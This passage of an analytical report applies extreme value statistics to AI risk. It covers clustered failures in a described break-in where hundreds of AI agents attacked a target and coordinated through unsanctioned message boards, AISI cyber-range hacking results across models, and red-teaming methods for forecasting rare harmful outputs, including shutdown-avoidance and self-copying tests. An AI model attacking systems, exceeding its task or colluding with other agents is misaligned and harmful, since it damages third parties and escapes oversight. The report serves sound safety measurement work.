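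The stronger evidence that the agents influenced one another is that agents with many different tasks converged on the same target, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours of a message reporting progress. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The number of attackers alone does not prove influence, because about 700 would also have attacked if each had independently had a 58% chance of doing so.

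These numbers are approximate. Three people had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it and found that the agents made errors. These agents were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Still, errors in classifying individual agents would have to be enormous to account for the difference between 700 and one.

### The same average with a different tail

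An estimate of 0.001 per agent could be correct on average and still fail to show the risk of such an attack. Suppose there are 583 batches of 1,200 agents each. In one batch, something goes wrong that leads 700 agents to attack, and no agent attacks in the other 582. The average number of attackers per batch is 700/583, or about 1.2, the same as if each agent independently had a 0.001 chance of attacking.

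| | Independent failures | Failures with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attackers per batch | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a batch has none | 30% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a batch has 700 | practically zero | 0.17% |

If attacks have a common cause, a company that ran one batch a day would have a 53% chance of going a whole year without an attacker, which would give it a clean record of 438,000 agent runs. The rule of three, which assumes that runs are independent, would then put the failure rate below 1 in 146,000, although the true average is 1 in 1,000.

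The formula for correlated ensemble members in weather simulations gives the effective sample size here too. In this example, the correlation between two agents in the same batch is about 0.58, so 1,200 agents are worth

1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.58) ≈ 1.7

independent ones.

The agents in the real attack shared a model, a task and messages, each of which reduces the effective sample size differently. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one unreleased research model. More copies of it would help measure how often that model fails in a given situation, but would provide little evidence about other models.

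The shared benchmark exposed many agents to the same trigger. Its creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Repeating it therefore produces many more agents stuck on impossible tasks but provides little information about agents whose tasks are possible.

Messages between agents create a more direct form of dependence, since one agent's discovery changes what the others do. They can also increase the harm. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. An analyst who estimated the worst outcome by testing agents one at a time would miss this effect.

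Agents' failures can be dependent even when the agents do not communicate. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was working alone, but all four took place in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left internet access open. One incident consisted of four runs of the same test, all of which attacked the same target.

Siren's results need a similar correction. 杨 reports that with three safeguards combined, none of five models showed the most serious failure in a test of more than 1,700 scenarios. If each model ran each scenario once and the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on each model's failure rate would be about 0.18%. But Siren has only 26 sandbox designs. If all scenarios within a design have the same outcome, there are only 26 independent trials and the bound is about 11%.

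### Counting clusters

Extreme value theory has a standard measure of this kind of dependence, called the extremal index and written θ. It is between 0 and 1 and, for a very high threshold, roughly equals one divided by the average number of extreme observations in a cluster. If F(u) is the chance that a single observation stays below a high level u, the chance that all n observations do is about

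F(u)^(nθ)

The maximum of n dependent observations behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones. Coles's clusters of cold days in Ohio averaged two to six days, so θ is about 0.5 to 0.17.

With weather data, analysts treat two cold days as separate events only if enough milder days lie between them. The number of events then gives their frequency, and the coldest day in each gives its severity.

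To apply this to agents, the analyst has to group failures by cause, because agents that run in parallel have no natural order in time. The grouping is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's seven runs could count as seven events, four incidents or one faulty arrangement with one partner, which would give θ values of 1, 0.57 and 0.14. Taking the worst member of each cluster would understate the severity of the Hugging Face attack, because the damage came from the group, so the harm should be measured for the attack as a whole.

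If the 700 attackers were independent events, we could estimate their expected number under the same conditions to within about 7%. Counting them as a single cluster gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number of attacks over the same amount of exposure, a factor of more than 200. We also cannot tell from one cluster whether the next would involve seven agents or 7,000.

### Reporting thresholds and near misses

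California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This is probably because the state's law, SB 53, defines reportable incidents largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and there were no reports that the break-in had injured anyone.

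OpenAI did notify the European Union. A count based on California's mandatory reports would omit an incident that European authorities knew about and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe the company had seen.

A legal reporting threshold limits the data just as the threshold in a peaks-over-threshold analysis does. If no incident exceeds it, nobody can estimate the tail from the reports. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The second change matters because both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents began in tests, before any customer was involved.

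Near misses would provide far more data, as they did for nuclear reactors. But the number of reports would jump when the new rule took effect, even if agents failed no more often. Companies would also need a common definition of a near miss, because depending on how strict it was, it could cover anywhere from a few to most of the tens of thousands of episodes in the September report.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must keep. Tracing would help analysts decide which failures belong to the same cluster. In its seven main recommendations, GovAI does not explicitly ask companies to publish exposure data, such as the number of agent runs. Without such data, analysts could not calculate a failure rate even from a complete list of near misses.

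### Whether the break-in was a one-off

Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved and because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. This view has some support, since the attack depended on several conditions that OpenAI can change, including the impossible tasks, the unintended means of communication and the very large number of agents running at once.

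But parts of the attack had happened before. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May. About 5% of the attackers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's incidents also involved different models and no message board, so removing the board would not have prevented them. Wijk and colleagues could not settle whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

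In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its own incidents were disclosed. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5.

The simple formula for weather years gives a baseline for judging the prediction that later incidents will be milder. If incidents were independent and nothing had changed, the next n would have a 50% chance of including one worse than any of the first n. The one-off view therefore depends on the new controls having made severe incidents rarer. To test that, researchers will need to count later attacks as clusters and record the number and kind of agent runs in which attacks could have happened.

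## Simulated network attacks across successive AI models

Analysts of real break-ins struggle to count the attacks and the runs in which an attack could have happened. In simulated attacks, testers choose the number of runs and record every result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs such tests on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. But the models change every few months, so testers may learn little about a new model from an earlier one's results.

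### Results from April to December 2026

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

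A newer version of the model did better a month later. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models attempted it.

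| Reported | Model | Network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
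| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

These success rates were measured under particular conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further caveats. The network had automated security controls but nobody monitoring for intruders or responding to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start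 than the institute had intended, although they had no login details.

All 23 successful runs also took place on one network, Zero Energy. They are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably break into that network, but only a sample of one for estimating how many others the models could break into. If Zero Energy were a random draw from some group of networks, one success would put the 95% lower bound on the vulnerable share at only 5%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

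### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could show

For a small number of trials without a success, the rule of three is slightly too loose, and the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts, as each Astra model did, the bound is 22%. It applies to that model on that network, with the same starting access, instructions and budget. Thesis9 reports the institute's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

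Sol's failures give no upper bound on its successors' success rates. Even if a newer model is never worse than an older one, Sol's success rate is only a minimum for GPT-6 Astra's, and that minimum could be zero. Failures do give an upper bound for weaker models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its runs, which puts its success rate above 76%, and any model at least as capable should also exceed that under the same conditions.

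The result for The Last Ones illustrates the same point. Ten failures by Claude Opus 4.6 gave an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. That bound may have been correct for Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview then succeeded in 30% of its attempts.

Even for Sol, failure on Zero Energy was weak evidence of safety elsewhere. Instances of Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems during testing.

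A time limit can also turn a success into a failure. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42.6 hours. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have solved Zero Energy in at most 5 of 11 runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved it in at least 6 of 12. Both models have perfect scores, so this difference is visible only if the time to success is recorded.

### Success as a function of capability

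To use one model's results to predict another's, an analyst needs to link them. Nonstationary weather models do this by letting the distribution of extremes move with global temperature. Here, the success rate can move with a measure of capability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (c − d)

The left side is the log-odds of success, where p is the probability that a run succeeds. The model's capability is c, and the network's difficulty, d, is the capability at which half of the runs succeed. The steepness b determines how quickly p rises as capability passes d.

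Both versions of Mythos Preview had some successes and some failures on The Last Ones, so the results provide some information about the slope. The success rate rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, which raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 0.41, an increase of about 1.25. But the approximate 95% interval for this increase runs from −0.6 to 3.1, so these 20 runs are not enough to confirm that the newer version was better. Its success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence of improvement.

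### Complete separation

For Zero Energy, by contrast, the difference between Sol and the Astra models is obvious, but the slope cannot be estimated because there were no mixed results.

Suppose that Sol has a capability of 0, both Astra models have a capability of 1, and Sol failed 12 times. If d is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Steepness b | Sol's success rate | Astra models' success rate | Chance of 12 failures and 23 successes | Success rate of a model with capability 0.3 |
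|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 79% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 99.8% | 2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Every increase in b makes the observed results more likely, so b has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. This problem, called complete separation, occurs whenever every model below some capability fails and every model above it succeeds. Statistical software typically gives a warning, or reports a very large slope with an even larger standard error.

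The data rule out a gentle slope. With b = 2, the chance of these results is below 1 in 20,000 for any value of d. But the data set no upper limit on b, and if b is large, they barely constrain d. With b = 100, a network difficulty of either 0.1 or 0.9 would fit the results almost perfectly, yet a model with a capability of 0.3 would almost certainly succeed if the difficulty were 0.1 and fail if it were 0.9.

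Running Sol and the Astra models thousands more times would barely help if the results stayed the same. Testing a model between them would help more, as would varying the token budget until one model succeeds only some of the time. Alternatively, the analyst could put a prior distribution on b. The resulting estimate is finite but depends heavily on the prior, as it does when a record contains no failures.

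Even with the slope from The Last Ones, the analyst would need to know how much harder Zero Energy is. Thesis9 reports that the institute cannot quantify the difference precisely.

### Time horizons and capability indices

The formula also needs a value for c. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve like the one above, using the logarithm of the human expert's time as the difficulty.

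In principle, the institute's results can be placed on this scale. The Last Ones represents 20 hours of human work. The first version of Mythos Preview solved it in fewer than half of its ten runs, and the newer version solved it in more than half of its ten. But the 95% intervals for their success rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Both include 50%, so it is unclear whether either version's time horizon on this kind of task was above or below 20 hours.

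The comparison for Zero Energy requires an estimate of how long human attackers would take. The widely reported five months is how long the institute spent designing, building and securing the network, not how long an attack would take.

Forecasters can also extrapolate time horizons to future models, but the growth rate is uncertain. The institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to the website Tokenfeed. If the best model has a time horizon of five hours and each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to the log-odds of success, its chance of completing a 20-hour task is 12%. A year later, the best model's chance would be 38% at the slower growth rate and 63% at the faster one. Uncertainty about how much each doubling adds to the log-odds would widen this range further.

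The other candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers OpenAI's own version. A combined score is less vulnerable to the quirks of one test, and it can compare models that took different sets of benchmarks. However, two models with the same overall score can differ in their ability to attack networks. A score based on cyber tests alone would be more relevant, but it would come from fewer tests and might soon reach its ceiling, where every strong model scores close to 100% and the score no longer distinguishes between them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 models were already becoming too capable for hacking benchmarks to measure well.

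The institute's forecasts have a poor recent record. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer", but models solved it the first time it was used. Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. The reported errors were in the same direction, so they look more like underestimated growth than random noise. They do not show how well METR's or Epoch's measure would have predicted the Zero Energy result. A fair test would require a forecast made from that measure in advance.

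Testing the new model itself gave a better warning. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model, the highest level of cyber risk on its scale. A model can meet that threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower. The warning was useful for deciding on safeguards, but it came only after OpenAI had trained the model.

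Even a capability measure that perfectly predicted success on a cyber range would not predict harm. Epoch AI describes sceptics who argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, which safeguards are active and how quickly defenders respond, all of which can change after a test. KBY Technologies reports that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four to six months, and that the National Cyber Security Centre expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

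### Whether partial progress gives early warning

Under pass/fail scoring, a run that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. Scoring the steps separately might show that a model is getting close to finishing. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, but it completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22.

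A simple model shows how much information this adds. Suppose that every step has the same probability of success, s, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

s × (1 − s³²) / (1 − s)

and the probability of finishing is s³². For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps implies that s is about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of finishing. For Mythos Preview, s is about 97.6% and the chance is 46%. The actual results were 0 of 10 and 3 of 10, both lower than predicted. Chance could explain the differences, but the later steps may also be harder. Still, an analyst who saw an average of 16 steps had good reason to expect a full success soon, even though the success rate was zero.

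Where a model gets stuck can also be informative. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower a month later.

The same arithmetic explains why success can seem to come suddenly. If s rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. Skill may improve steadily while the overall success rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly. With only a few models to test, the whole climb can happen between one release and the next.

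Scores on separate skills gave little warning of the change from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two on individual tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores on the first two were already so high that they left little room to measure improvement. Its results on harder tests were more useful because they showed substantial ability and left plenty of room for improvement. It had solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. Still, an analyst could not have predicted from these results whether the next model would solve Zero Energy.

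Success may also require something that the sub-tasks do not measure. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. If Zero Energy could be solved only this way, scores on familiar techniques would not have shown where the threshold was. But a new ability is hard to distinguish from an old one that has become reliable enough to notice. The label "hardened" is also ambiguous. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the institute considered Zero Energy hardened.

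On balance, partial progress is better for recognising that a success may be near than for predicting which model will achieve it. It is also harder to measure without a planted route, because there is no fixed list of steps to score. The institute plans to test Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with access already gained. If models succeed only when they start with access, the results will show that gaining access is the part of the attack that still stops them.

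## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from red-team queries

A simulated network attack can take an AI model many hours, so the UK AI Security Institute had only about a dozen runs per model. Chatbot answers take seconds, so developers can check thousands before release. But language models in use receive billions of queries a day, while typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

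Many test queries come from red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. By the rule of three, a model that refuses all 1,000 harmful queries in a test could still give 3 million harmful answers to a billion similar ones. A much larger test may also miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably find no failures, but ten billion prompts in real use would produce about 100.

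Forecasting such failures requires more information from each test query than a pass or a fail.

### Elicitation probability

A chatbot's output is partly random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer when it is repeated. The elicitation probability, p, is the probability that one fixed query draws a given unwanted behaviour from a model. Queries with p = 1/1,000 and p = 1/1,000,000,000 will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to draw the behaviour on any one try.

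Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a set of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

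These can differ greatly. Here are two invented models, each answering a million queries:

| | Every query has p = 1/1,000,000 | One query has p = 0.9 and the rest have 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

Blocking one query would fix the second model. The first will probably produce a harmful output even though it has no especially dangerous query to block.

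### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a large set from the highest ones in a small test. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score ψ rises with p, from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, so extending a trend in ψ always gives a probability between 0 and 1, however far the trend is extended.

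The method assumes that the maximum of many scores approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, the member of the GEV family with ξ = 0. If μ is its location and β its scale, the chance of a value above ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp{ −exp(−(ψ − μ)/β) }

For large ψ, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is nearly ε. S(ψ) is therefore close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line:

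ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is −1/β and b is μ/β. The upper tail of the scores has this form as long as their maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, even if the individual scores don't follow one. In that case, b takes a different value.

In practice, the analyst takes the ten highest test scores, estimates S for each from its rank, and fits a and b by least squares. The highest of 1,000 scores, for instance, counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that score and −ln n = aQ(n) + b. Rearranging gives the forecast:

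Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print ln n − b instead of ln n + b. This must be a mistake, because their preceding line has a plus sign and Schwarzer and Niekum also use one.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.405. That is the same as multiplying −ln p by two thirds:

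| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

The highest probability expected in the test is 1 in 10,000, yet the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that works about once in 60 attempts. (With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 99.6% for 100,000 queries and 98.6% for 100, where the data show 0.0001%.)

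The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 query had p = 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%. With 10⁻³·⁵ it would be 6.4%, about 22 times as high. The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover only the range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by twice that range, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six times.

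The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on analogy. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law as training compute increases, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries is a similar kind of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it does not establish that ξ is zero, as a Gumbel tail requires. Analysts of Venezuelan rainfall also fixed ξ at zero, and their checks revealed no problem until the disaster of 1999.

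### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which is the version before it was trained as an assistant.

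A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a prewritten harmful sentence without sampling any answers. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a single key word in that sentence, because whole sentences rarely reached a high probability.

They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The baseline's forecast of the tail depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

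| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50-fold) | 2.4 (250-fold) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (20-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

The log-normal method also underestimated the worst-query risk more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimating is the more dangerous kind of error. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too high more often than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to estimating S from rank. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the fitted scores rise too quickly as n grows.

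Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2,500-fold. The method is therefore usually close but sometimes very wrong, and its forecasts have no margin of error to help a developer tell which. The share of forecasts within a factor of ten rose to 86% in larger tests, with 900 test queries and 90,000 others.

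The probability of one fixed sentence also understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities in this experiment, since a forecast of 50% can be too low by a factor of two at most. When no test query had produced the key word in more than half of its answers but a later query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

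The method also worked on misaligned behaviour. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error for worst-query risk on single questions was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well on averages and other summaries of ten questions. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

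None of these experiments approaches the scale of real use. The larger query sets were at most 900 times the size of the test sets, and with 100,000 queries per substance, the researchers could check each forecast for 50,000 or more queries only once per model. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a slightly curved tail can look straight over two or three orders of magnitude and still deviate far from a straight line over six.

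### Importance sampling

Sampling is an inefficient way to measure an elicitation probability. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, measuring it to within about 10% takes around a million answers to the same query.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared less compute-intensive methods on a simpler problem. They fed random text to very small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured using about 4.3 billion runs for each kind of text. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

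Some of their methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Others used importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change in distribution. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it often finds none for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. They also show that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. A method that tends to overestimate can rank first when underestimates carry a heavy penalty, but fall behind other methods when both errors count equally.

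Wu and Hilton varied the input and let the model always pick its likeliest token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, and use a second model as a judge to decide which answers are harmful. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

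estimated p = (1/k) × sum over k answers of [P(answer) / A(answer)] × h(answer)

P is the probability of the answer under the original model, and A is its probability under the altered model. The value of h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's true rate. If the researchers had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

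In the real experiments, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The reduction was smaller than in this example, probably because a real model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and the altered model's most likely wordings differ from the original's.

That mismatch can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose that half the original model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the altered model gives only once in 100,000 attempts. In 99.5% of experiments with 500 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, one such answer appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. Angell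 and colleagues reduce the problem by searching for an altered model that stays close to the original on harmful answers.

Their check against ordinary sampling covers only the more common failures. They left out queries that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, and a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer per sample would be left out 37% of the time. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and ordinary sampling cannot confirm those.

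The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers send the model random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

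### Repeated samples and reworded queries

Angell and colleagues also measured how much testing only one answer per query can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful queries from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They generated the single answer by always taking the model's most likely next token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
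|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per query can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in samples of up to about 1,000 answers per query, but to more queries in larger samples.

The wording of a query also affects its elicitation probability. For each of 309 queries, the researchers had another language model write 25 paraphrases without trying to make them more effective, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability was below one in a million, but for the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases it was 19%.

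The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the researchers sampled from the models directly. They drew 100 answers for each of 100 queries, first with the original wording and then with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

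An elicitation probability describes one wording of a request. A developer who measures it precisely for a benchmark query still knows little about how the model will respond when users make the same request in their own words.

### Forecasts for unseen queries

Angell and colleagues next tested whether the estimates for some queries could predict the worst-query risk among others. They put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and used the other 70% to represent real use. They found that the predictions were reliable.

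This is an easy test because the researchers divided the paraphrases at random, which very likely put some paraphrases of every query in both sets. The probability that all 25 paraphrases of a query land in the second set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so the expected number of such queries among the 309 is 0.04. The experiment shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but real users also make new requests. Keeping all 25 paraphrases of each query in the same set would have tested whether the estimates carry over to new requests too.

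The forecast also involves no extrapolation. The paper cites extreme value theory, but its Appendix F explains that the calculation uses only the empirical distribution, meaning the observed share of test queries at each level. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

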